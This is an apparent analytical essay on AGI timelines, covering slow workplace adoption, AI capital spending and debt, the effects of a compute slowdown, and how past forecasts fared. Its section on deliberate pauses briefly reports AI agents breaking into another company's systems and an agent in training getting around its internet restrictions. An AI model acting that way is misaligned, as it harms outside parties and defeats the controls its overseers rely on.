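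Employment data also show slow change. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Federal Reserve economists who found that the number of American software engineers was still growing, though about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. In March 2025, New York began asking companies whether AI had contributed to mass layoffs. By late May 2026 only one had said yes, in a filing that covered 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies report this themselves, so the true number could be higher. But in a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor also cite, 59% of American hiring managers said they emphasise AI when explaining hiring freezes or layoffs because it sounds better than financial trouble.

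Few people use the best AI systems yet. Karpathy estimated in October 2026 that about six billion people had barely used language models, one to two billion used free tools for simple tasks, and around 20 million used leading models professionally in fields such as programming and mathematics. These are rough guesses, but they suggest that most workplaces haven't yet tried the systems that forecasts of short timelines rely on.

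### Research that need not wait for the economy

AI companies can avoid many of these delays when they automate their own research. They get new models before anyone else, don't need outside customers to adopt them, and can reorganise a research team in weeks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. It says that this trend, with enough computing power, points towards AI that designs its own successor, but that this outcome isn't inevitable.

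AI companies have bottlenecks too. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before, despite the eightfold increase in code. The two figures cover different periods, so the comparison is loose. Still, a doubling is much more than the 30% increase in releases on GitHub, which suggests that an AI company can turn extra code into progress more easily than most software teams.

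Narayanan takes self-improving AI seriously, but he thinks the phrase covers very different achievements. At one extreme, AI might test thousands of small changes to a model's design and keep the ones that work, much as older automated tuning programs do. At the other, it would replace the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide. He expects AI to do any task that people can specify clearly, while people keep the work between tasks, which is harder to describe. He also worries that researchers who rely on the same few models will have increasingly similar ideas. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) adds that an automated research team could still run short of the data it needs to train better models.

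AI companies' ability to automate their own research weakens the slow-adoption argument most for the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher, because both could arrive before hospitals, courts and insurers change much. It weakens the argument less for AGI, which would also need the unwritten knowledge of doctors, lawyers and managers. Faster research might supply continual learning or better reliability, but much of that knowledge is available only where those people work.

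Transformative AI depends most on the outside world. Narayanan points out that clinical trials often involve thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years, and that faster AI can't remove this delay. He also suspects that many tasks are like predicting the exact weather a year ahead, which chaos makes impossible. Drug trials are less clearly limited in this way, because better candidates would fail less often and regulators could approve shorter trials. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 could therefore bring the economic transformation forward from the mid-2040s, but how far would depend partly on how quickly people allowed medicine, construction and manufacturing to change.

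## The investment behind AI progress and what could end it

Forecasts of AGI by 2029 assume that AI companies will get far more computing power every year, which they need to train larger models, test research ideas and serve customers. The world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year because companies have spent more each year and chips have improved. In autumn 2026, investors began to doubt that the spending would pay off. The effect on AGI timelines depends on when spending slows and whether AI can by then improve with fewer new chips.

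### From $410 billion to a trillion

Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, together spent about $410 billion in 2025 on long-lived assets, mainly data centres and chips. This kind of spending is called capital expenditure. In spring 2026 they planned to increase it by 77% that year, to about $725 billion.

The plans totaled at least $640 billion in January, $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion in October, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026). Only Microsoft cut its plan in October, by $5 billion, because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

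None of the four has given a total for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Outside forecasts differ partly because they cover different companies. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026) reports the estimate from the credit-rating agency Moody's, Al-Eqtisadiah's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026) reports the one from the bank Goldman Sachs, and Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports the one from the market research firm TrendForce.

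| Forecaster | Companies counted | Spending in 2027 | Growth on 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald | The same four | About $1 trillion | About 37% |
| Moody's | Five large cloud companies and CoreWeave | Could exceed $1 trillion | From more than $800 billion |
| Goldman Sachs | Five large cloud companies | $1.2 trillion | More than 50% |
| TrendForce | Nine, four of them Chinese | More than $1.5 trillion | 60% |

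These totals leave out SpaceX, which also builds AI. It plans to spend $278 billion on data centres in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Some of the increase in spending will cover higher prices for memory and other components rather than add computing power. TrendForce lists these prices among the reasons for the increase, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026).

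If the four companies' spending kept growing by 77% a year, it would reach about $4 trillion in 2029 ($725 billion × 1.77³), which would be extraordinary but not impossible. World output is about $107 trillion by Ege Erdil's figures, so this would be between 3% and 4% of it, depending on how much the world economy grows by then. Goldman Sachs already expects AI spending in the United States to reach nearly 4% of the American economy by the end of 2027, using a broader measure that includes intellectual property (CNA, *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027*, 2026).

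Two more years at the same rate would take spending to $12.6 trillion, more than a tenth of world output. Growth of 77% a year therefore has to end by about 2031, unless AI has made the world much richer by then. It will probably end sooner. At TrendForce's rate of 60% a year, spending would be about $3 trillion in 2029, and at Fitzgerald's 37% it would be $1.9 trillion.

Other forecasts imply an even sharper slowdown. According to Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, the European Central Bank cites estimates that the biggest American technology companies could spend a total of about $5.5 trillion by 2030. If that total covers the same four companies from 2026 to 2030, their spending would grow by only about 20% a year.

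### Why companies keep investing

AI companies already make money from systems that fall well short of AGI. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue rose 103% in a year, to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Amazon's rose 39%, to $46 billion. Google says it has more demand for its data centres than it can meet. These sales would continue through a year of disappointing research, because most workplaces haven't yet tried the best existing models. Profits might fall, though, since rivals would have time to catch up and cut prices.

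The possibility of replacing human labour can justify spending more than current sales would. Using Erdil's figure of $20 trillion a year for remote work, a company that saw a 5% chance of capturing a tenth of it would value that chance at $100 billion a year. But this incentive depends entirely on expectations, so a bad year would weaken it more than other incentives to invest. The revenue would look both less likely and further away, and for an investor who wants a 10% return, a five-year delay alone cuts its present value by 38%.

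Companies also invest because they fear losing to rivals. According to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026), Google put more AI into its search engine to stay relevant as chatbots became popular, even though this made search less profitable. If one company had a disappointing year, it would probably fear its rivals more, but if they all had one, each could cut spending more safely because the others would be cutting too. Fear of rivals could therefore keep spending high for years and then stop doing so within months.

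Competition between governments would probably last longest, because military and diplomatic rivals don't need AI to make a profit. But governments can also restrict the supply of computing power. In October 2025, according to Transformer's *We're all behind The Curve*, the US Senate passed a measure requiring American chipmakers to put American customers first, while China announced controls on exports of rare earths, which chipmakers need. The policy analyst Dean Ball said the Chinese controls could mean "lights out" for the American AI boom. Private companies also pay for most of the data centres, and a government would need hundreds of billions of dollars a year to replace their spending.

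Existing data centres would probably keep running through a bad year too. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment, which usually last six years, and the rest on data centres, which last seven to 40 years. Once a company owns a chip, it makes sense to keep running it as long as customers pay more than the cost of electricity and upkeep, even if the company never recovers the purchase price.

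If spending fell, computing power would therefore keep growing, but more slowly. The table assumes that total computing power has been growing 3.3-fold a year, that each dollar buys 40% more of it every year, and that companies retire no chips.

| What happens to yearly spending | Growth of the stock in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays flat | 2.0 times | 1.7 times | 1.6 times |
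| It halves, then stays flat | 1.5 times | 1.5 times | 1.4 times |

If a crash halved spending, companies would still have 50% more computing power a year later. This supports Croucher's view that a bad period for AI's investors won't necessarily hurt the technology. But progress since 2023 has relied on computing power growing much faster than 50% a year.

Contracts also make a sudden stop less likely. At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to computing capacity and infrastructure, of which about $70 billion is due within 12 months, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). More than 90% is due later, which leaves time to renegotiate if revenue disappoints, so the contracts make computing power more certain for 2027 than for 2029.

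### What a year's spending has to earn

Suppose companies keep half of their revenue after paying running costs such as electricity and staff. To earn back the $725 billion within five years, they would need $145 billion a year after those costs, which requires $290 billion a year in revenue. They would need more if they had to pay interest or satisfy shareholders.

| Yearly return that investors require | Revenue needed at a 50% margin | Revenue needed at a 30% margin |
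|---|---|---|
| None | $290 billion | $483 billion |
| 5% | $335 billion | $558 billion |
| 10% | $383 billion | $638 billion |
| 18% | $464 billion | $773 billion |

Goldman Sachs estimates that five large cloud companies will need about $300 billion of AI revenue a year to break even. This is close to the figure for the simplest case in the table. But Goldman also expects those companies to spend $1.2 trillion in 2027, so it must be assuming a higher margin or longer-lasting equipment.

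The revenue required also grows with each new year of spending. At a 50% margin and with no return to investors, the companies need $164 billion of revenue a year to cover the $410 billion they spent in 2025. If they spend $1 trillion in 2027, they will need another $400 billion a year. By 2028, they would need about $850 billion a year to cover their spending from 2025 through 2027.

Cloud sales give a rough idea of whether this is possible. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, the combined quarterly cloud revenue of Google, Amazon and Microsoft's Azure rose by about $39 billion, equivalent to $157 billion a year. That nearly matches the $164 billion needed to repay the spending of 2025, which is a fairer comparison than the spending of 2026 because new data centres take time to open. But Meta has no comparable cloud business, some of the growth had nothing to do with AI, and some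 came from AI companies spending their investors' money. To repay the 2026 spending as well, cloud revenue would have to rise nearly twice as much in the next year.

This is demanding, but not absurd given how fast Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue has grown. It would become much harder if spending kept growing by 77% a year and revenue growth slowed.

### Electricity, memory and public opposition

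Even well-funded companies can't immediately get everything a data centre needs. Moody's says a grid connection can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in some European centres, so the developers of several American projects plan to generate their own electricity. Suppliers of memory for AI systems have already sold almost all of their production for 2027 and 2028. Moody's still expects data-centre capacity to grow in 2027, but it expects American construction to be slower and more expensive than planned.

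These shortages limit how much companies can speed up. A company that wanted to triple its orders for 2028 might not find enough memory at any reasonable price. But the shortages also make a collapse in 2027 less likely, because companies have already reserved much of what they need.

Public opposition could add to the delay. Share prices fell after voters backed limits on data centres in the American midterm elections of November 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Goldman Sachs considers the election result only a limited risk to AI investment. Companies can move a project to another state or country, but they may then have to wait again for a grid connection.

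### Debt and the November sell-off

Until recently, the largest technology companies could pay for their data centres out of profits. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $45 billion more than their businesses brought in, whereas a year earlier they had $36 billion left over. According to Fitzgerald, these three companies and Microsoft together had $62 billion left after capital expenditure over the latest 12 months, down 70% from a year earlier.

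They are making up the difference by borrowing and selling shares. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion from investors and Meta $95 billion. According to Moody's, five large cloud companies had about $770 billion of debt in mid-2026 and another $2.8 trillion of commitments that mostly don't count as debt. Those commitments included about $1 trillion of data-centre leases that had not yet begun. Moody's thinks most of the five can borrow more, but warns that higher financing costs could eventually limit spending, especially at companies with weaker finances.

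CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, is already in that position. Its bonds due in 2031 yielded almost 18% in late November, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). In the repayment table, a company that pays 18% interest needs 60% more revenue than one that pays none.

Many AI companies also invest in their own customers, which critics call circular financing. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, although nobody outside the two companies has paid for any AI. The arrangement works if customers arrive later, but if they don't, the chipmaker loses its sales and the value of its investment at the same time.

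Anthropic has financial links of this kind. When it listed on the stock market in November, it sold $26 billion of shares privately to investors including Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. Amazon and Google together already owned more than a quarter of the company. Daily Sabah's *'Huge repricing'* quotes the European Central Bank's warning that such links make AI-related debt even harder to assess. Anthropic also earned $17 billion from customers in the third quarter, so it doesn't depend only on its suppliers' money.

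Anthropic's listing showed that investors would still provide large sums but could also change their minds quickly. On 19 November, the company sold shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) describes as a record. The shares closed at $97.17 that day but fell as low as $73.85 six days later, in a sell-off that also took Alphabet's shares to 35% below their midyear level.

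Investors seem to have lost confidence in the financing more than in AI itself. Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier. But interest rates were rising, technology companies were borrowing heavily, and Nvidia's chief executive had resigned in a scandal, though the board soon reinstated him. Anthropic keeps the money it raised, whatever happens to its share price. But Goldman Sachs doesn't expect the company to bring in more cash than it spends in any year before 2030, so it may well need investors again before then.

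The sell-off does not prove that the boom is over. In October 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, described parts of the AI industry as a bubble, but the largest companies then planned their biggest increase in spending so far. If investors stay cautious this time, the effect will probably be greatest on data centres due to open in 2028 or later, because companies have already ordered and financed much of the equipment for 2027.

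### Deliberate pauses

Companies might also slow down because they think their AI is becoming dangerous. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into another company's systems. In September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models that involved tools. It said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

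Amodei called for a longer slowdown across the industry in a September essay. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports his view that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. On the day Anthropic listed, he promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not give in to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Shareholders who paid $83 a share may press the company to move faster.

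A two-week pause hardly affects a forecast, since AI's time horizon takes about ten times as long to double. A two-year pause by every leading company would move AGI from 2028 to 2030 if progress then continued at its old pace. The delay could be shorter than the pause, because companies could keep building data centres and use the extra computing power to catch up. After one year, they would have about three times as much. The delay could also be longer, since a company with no new models to sell might struggle to pay for those data centres. If only one company paused, its rivals would probably still reach AGI at about the same time.

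### Why AGI may be likelier before 2030 than just after

Spending can't keep growing much faster than the economy, so the growth of computing power must eventually slow. Todd expected the slowdown between about 2028 and 2032. If researchers are most likely to discover how to build AGI while computing power is growing quickly, the chance of AGI in any given year should be higher before the slowdown than after it.

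An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing power has a 20% chance of producing AGI, and computing power grows 3.3-fold a year until the end of 2030. Suppose that spending is then flat but chips keep improving, so computing power grows 1.4-fold a year.

| Period | Chance of AGI in each year, if it has not yet arrived | Chance that AGI arrives in this period |
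|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 11% | 37% |
| 2031–2040 | 3% | 17% |

AGI is about twice as likely to arrive in the first four years as in the following ten. But the median arrival date is early 2038, because the total probability passes 50% only after several slow years.

The example makes the change too sudden. Even if spending stopped growing at the end of 2030, the stock of computing power would nearly double in 2031, so the yearly chance would fall over several years. The slowdown could also come later than 2030 if AI earned enough to pay for its own growth, which is possible if revenue keeps growing as it has since 2024. Or it could come earlier. If the November sell-off turned out to be the start, some of the probability now placed before 2030 would move to later decades.

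The argument is weaker if AGI needs a new idea more than it needs more computation. If AGI requires the replacement for language models that Richard Sutton wants, a small team might discover it as easily in 2034 as in 2028. More computing power would still let researchers test more ideas, but their chance of success would depend less on how fast computing power was growing.

### How much a slowdown would delay AI

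Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate the delay by connecting computing power to METR's time horizons. In their model, the horizon depends on the computing power used in training and on the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need computing power. Both the horizon and OpenAI's research computing power had grown at roughly constant rates for years, and under these assumptions

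growth rate of the time horizon = *c* × growth rate of computing power

where *c* is a constant. If the growth rate of computing power halves, the growth rate of the horizon halves too. The result changes little when research staff are included, since the horizon's growth then falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's projection of its spending, which implied that computing power would grow more slowly from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI would complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029, and would reach an 80% success rate seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after growth has slowed. If extra computing power also brings diminishing returns, the delay for week-long tasks would be seven years instead of two.

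Those dates now look too late because they are based on the older seven-month trend. The table below applies the same rule to a 40-hour horizon in September 2026 that doubles every four months, and assumes that the growth rate of computing power halves in January 2028.

| Task length at 50% success | Without a slowdown | With the slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | May 2027 | May 2027 | None |
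| One year | July 2028 | February 2029 | 7 months |
| Ten years | August 2029 | April 2031 | 20 months |

A slowdown in 2028 would therefore have little effect on the forecasts of people who think AGI requires only the ability to do year-long tasks. It would have a much larger effect on forecasts that use a harder milestone. The effect would also be larger if AI's judgement is well behind its coding, since more of the remaining progress would then have to happen during the slowdown.

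Whitfill and colleagues' evidence for the rule is fairly thin. They tested one of its predictions on two families of models and found a good fit, with some sign of diminishing returns, but they don't consider the result decisive. The rule also treats computing power as the only input to better algorithms, which excludes a software-only feedback loop. METR's finding that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration suggests that other inputs can matter a great deal.

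AI that automates research might therefore make up for slower growth in computing power. By the formula that Barlark described, if computing power for research grew 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold, AI would have to double researchers' productivity every year to compensate. METR's estimate for Anthropic, taken at face value, implies a larger gain than that in the past year. But AI would have to keep doubling productivity every year, and even that would not replace the benefit of larger training runs.

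Greater efficiency could also help. Meta expects to make its AI model Muse more than ten times cheaper to run within a year. If it succeeds, the same chips could serve ten times as many customers, or Meta could use most of them for research. But cheaper AI might attract so many new users that no chips are left over.

If spending slows, efficiency gains and automated research are more likely to keep a forecast of AGI on track than a forecast of transformative AI. A company needs only enough computing power to build AGI once, and it may have that before the slowdown. Transforming the economy requires running AI workers in many industries at the same time. If each worker needs about as much computing power as Erdil assumes, the world would still have to buy trillions of dollars' worth of chips after AGI arrived.

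## How earlier forecasts turned out

Since 2022, most forecasts of how well AI would do on tests have been too low, while famous predictions that AI would soon replace people at work have mostly been premature. The errors on tests are a reason to expect AGI sooner than most surveys suggest, but those on jobs are a reason to expect it later.

### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by several groups, and by himself, with events up to October 2026. He concludes that almost everyone underestimated the pace of progress, superforecasters and the general public most of all, but experts too. Company leaders mostly overestimated it, but only slightly. Someone who assumed that what these leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

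| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Todd | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, 2030 | 75% | — | 50% | 97% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 14% | Well below 23% | Well below 23% | 23% | 33% or 53% by about the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 6 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | — | $90 billion | — | $225 billion, for all leading companies | $100 billion by July 2026 |

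FrontierMath is a benchmark of maths problems that could take a doctoral student several days. In 2025, only 23% of the experts surveyed in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* expected AI to score 90% or more by 2030. AI reached that score more than four years early. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025. Even in May 2026, traders in Manifold's online prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave only a 4% chance that AI would score at least 90% on the benchmark's hardest section by the end of the year, but GPT-6 Astra did so in September.

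LEAP's experts underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, but by less than it first appears. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected AI to reach 33% only by the end of 2030, and that GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed in December 2025. But a reader pointed out that the hard section had just 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and earlier models had between them already solved three. The experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 amounts to about two problems, three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved. Todd gives a higher score, 53%, for the end of 2025.

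LEAP's members forecast time horizons between 20 April and 11 May 2026, in a survey that gave the longest 80% horizon as 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's at 3 hours 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that this nearly matched what experts and superforecasters expected for the end of the year, more than seven months later. METR's November estimate of a 50% horizon of about 40 hours suggests an 80% horizon of about eight hours, if the usual fivefold gap holds. In that case, the forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public were all much too low, and AI has already reached a milestone that the median superforecaster expected in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037.

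Revenue also beat the forecasts. Even after OpenAI's correction, the two companies were earning about $120 billion a year by the end of September. Todd may have been too optimistic about revenue, though. If their combined revenue grows as fast in the fourth quarter as in the third, it will reach about $180 billion.

On one of these questions, the panel started from the survey's estimate that AI assisted with 2% of work in late 2024, which economists later revised to about 4%. Most members expected the share to reach 4% by the end of 2025, but Todd puts the actual figure at 5.7%. Their forecast was too low even though they overestimated growth, expecting the share to double when it seems to have grown by only about 40%.

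Todd, like most forecasters, correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now. This is the most important prediction that the cautious majority got right.

He is scoring his own forecasts, and the result supports the early dates he has argued for. But he reports that two of the five formal forecasts he scores were much too slow, while the other three were within the range he gave. He mainly blames the slow forecasts on not knowing, in early 2025, whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He often chose a figure halfway between that trend and the old one, and the faster trend continued.

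### Predictions about a famous proof

Forecasts about AI solving the Millennium Prize Problems missed in both directions, by very different amounts. Todd reports that the median answer in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey was that AI would not solve an open problem of this kind until about 2054. In June 2025, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which chose the problems, said that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about them. That August and September, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked 277 experts, whose median forecast was a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2027, while Todd put the chance at 7%.

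Other forecasts were too early. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve such a problem during 2025. The head of Google DeepMind said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one and would need a year or 18 months.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. Mathematicians may need several years to confirm the proof. If it is correct, McLau's forecast was nine months too early, the forecast by DeepMind's head was about two months too early and named the wrong company, and the academics' forecast was 28 years too late.

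### How *AI 2027* has held up

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025, and they regularly compare its pace with that of real events. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In August it raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%. At 75%, a year in the scenario takes 16 months in reality. The project calculated that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at that pace.

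The scenario did well on AI companies themselves. It correctly predicted the automation of coding in early 2026. It put Chinese companies about six months behind the American leaders, and its authors now estimate a gap of at least four months. But it underestimated how much AI companies would earn. It had the largest one earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

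The scenario did worse on how governments and the public would respond. In the story, China has merged its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, and the leading American company can protect its systems against organised criminals and disloyal staff. The authors think neither is true. They consider overestimating public attention their largest error, because the survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase in concern about AI.

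The overall percentage depends on which predictions the authors count. In August they dropped some whose dates had passed, including benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, so the rise from 65% doesn't by itself show that progress sped up. The most important measure, how much AI speeds up AI research, is also the least certain. In August the scenario was further ahead of reality on this measure than on any other. Three months later, after METR's report on Anthropic, the authors judged that reality was five months ahead of the scenario on it. Much of the change came from better information about Anthropic.

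Todd adds that *AI 2027* describes the outcome its authors thought most likely, which comes earlier than their median. They should therefore have expected events to happen somewhat later than in the scenario. He counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period.

### The authors' changing dates

The same people moved their forecast dates later with their December 2025 model and have since moved them earlier.

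| Date of forecast | Automated coder, Kokotajlo | Automated coder, Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | — |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | — |
| August 2026 | Little changed | Little changed | About the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo), about 2030 (Lifland) |
| November 2026 | — | — | 2027 (both) |

Comparing Kokotajlo's "late 2029" for the automated coder with his "2027" for the harder milestone understates how far he has moved.

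Some of April's change came from new data. METR had enlarged its set of tasks, and newly tested models such as Claude Opus 4.6 continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5. But Kokotajlo also changed his mind about the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need. According to the AI Futures Project, he lowered it from three years to one because Opus 4.6 impressed him. If the time horizon keeps doubling every four months, that change brings his forecast forward by about six months, a third of his total shift.

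Some of these revisions, including Lifland's, led to little net change. When *AI 2027* came out, his median for a coding milestone slightly stronger than an automated coder was 2030. Over the next year he moved his forecast nearly two years later and then back, and ended up expecting an automated coder in mid-2030.

### Forecasts that came too early

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that within five years computers would read medical scans better than people, and radiology would no longer be a profession. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists. Townhall's opinion piece *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) cites a projection that their number will grow by about 26% over the coming decades.

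In June 2026 remarks also quoted by Townhall, Hinton explained that he had overlooked that cheaper scans lead hospitals to do more of them. If AI lets each radiologist read twice as many scans, and doctors then order twice as many, hospitals need the same number of radiologists. He had also based his idea of the job on a former student who disliked dealing with people and only interpreted scans. Hinton was less wrong about the technology. He says American regulators have now approved around a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans.

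Forecasts of self-driving cars failed in a different way, because the technology itself was late. Elon Musk said almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that Tesla's cars would soon drive themselves. One member of the LEAP expert panel wrote that companies had spent more than 15 years and $100 billion on autonomous vehicles and were still expanding their robotaxi services. The panel's median expert expects autonomous vehicles to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030.

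Company leaders have also missed dates they forecast for AI in general. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that Musk expected AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. The same article quotes Dario Amodei's forecast of "2026 or 2027" and Sam Altman's view that AGI would probably arrive before the end of Donald Trump's presidential term. Amodei's and Altman's deadlines have not yet passed.

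Amodei did miss an earlier forecast. In March 2025 he said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Anthropic itself did not pass that share until sometime between May and November 2026, 14 to 20 months later. That is close to what Todd's rule for company leaders would predict. If he meant all the world's software, the forecast was off by more.

Two websites keep lists of such claims. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five by August, and only one had come true, a prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It counts the claims by Hinton, Amodei and Musk as failures, along with Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The verdict on Altman's prediction is debatable, since many programmers were using agents by then. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed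 their deadlines* lists 21 statements from the past ten years, but it collects mainly failures, so it can't show how often such predictions fail.

### Whether the pattern holds

According to Hanania's *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, people in the industry seem to have been right that AI would improve very quickly, but it has not yet transformed the world as they predicted.

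Open Philanthropy examined a Metaculus forecasting tournament with cash incentives and found that people underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers forecasts that 169 people made in 2022. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, and both groups underestimated AI's scores in mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

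A larger survey does not fit this pattern well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the answers of 421 people. Most were early in their AI careers, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, research engineering (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
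| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, security competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were nearly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Their largest error was on a real-world measure, revenue, which they underestimated. The survey had given them an outdated revenue figure to start from, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the right one, the usual assumption of two- to threefold growth would have produced a forecast of at most about $19 billion.

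Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the predictions 352 AI researchers made about 32 milestones in a 2016 survey. It judged them "just right", with about as many too early as too late. When the article was written, AI could write school essays but still couldn't fold laundry.

The forecasts that were too late are mostly medians from panels of hundreds of people, while those that were too early are mostly bold statements by famous individuals. Predictions that something will take thirty years rarely make headlines. When panels forecast GDP and employment, they expected little change and were right. A fair test would ask the same people about both benchmarks and jobs, over the same period.

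Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve at tasks that can be scored, and how much customers would pay for it. The predictions that failed early mostly assumed that once AI could do the most visible part of a job, it would soon be able to do the whole job, or people would stop hiring humans for it.

### What a benchmark record says about AGI

Someone who predicted benchmarks well from early 2025 to late 2026 has shown that they understand benchmarks. Their success would show that they also understand when AGI will arrive only if it were much more likely with a correct timeline than with a wrong one. In Epoch AI's analysis, people who expected AI to beat humans at every task by 2030 did slightly worse on the forecasting questions than people who expected it later, by a margin that could easily be chance. Ege Erdil and Eli Lifland could agree about next year's scores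 and still disagree by more than a decade about when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about what the scores mean.

For METR (2025), experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress, measured in effective compute, would become three times as fast. They agreed in advance that AI beating people on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench would be weak evidence of such an acceleration, since many already expected it by 2027. AI passed the human score on that benchmark in 2025. They considered better-than-human results on month-long, open-ended research projects stronger evidence, but even given such results, the median expert put the chance of the acceleration at only 20.5%, and the median superforecaster at 18%.

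The past 18 months also had fewer independent forecasting successes than it seems. FrontierMath scores, LiveCodeBench Pro scores and time horizons all rose faster than most people expected because one trend continued. Anyone who expected that trend to continue was right about all three, but their forecasts would all fail if it ended.

Few forecasters allow for this much uncertainty. Carlini (2025) asked readers of his website questions such as how the best AI system would rank in a programming contest, and had them give ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. Many of the ranges were so narrow that at most half of them can be right, whatever happens. He found this overconfidence among both sceptics and people who expect AGI soon.

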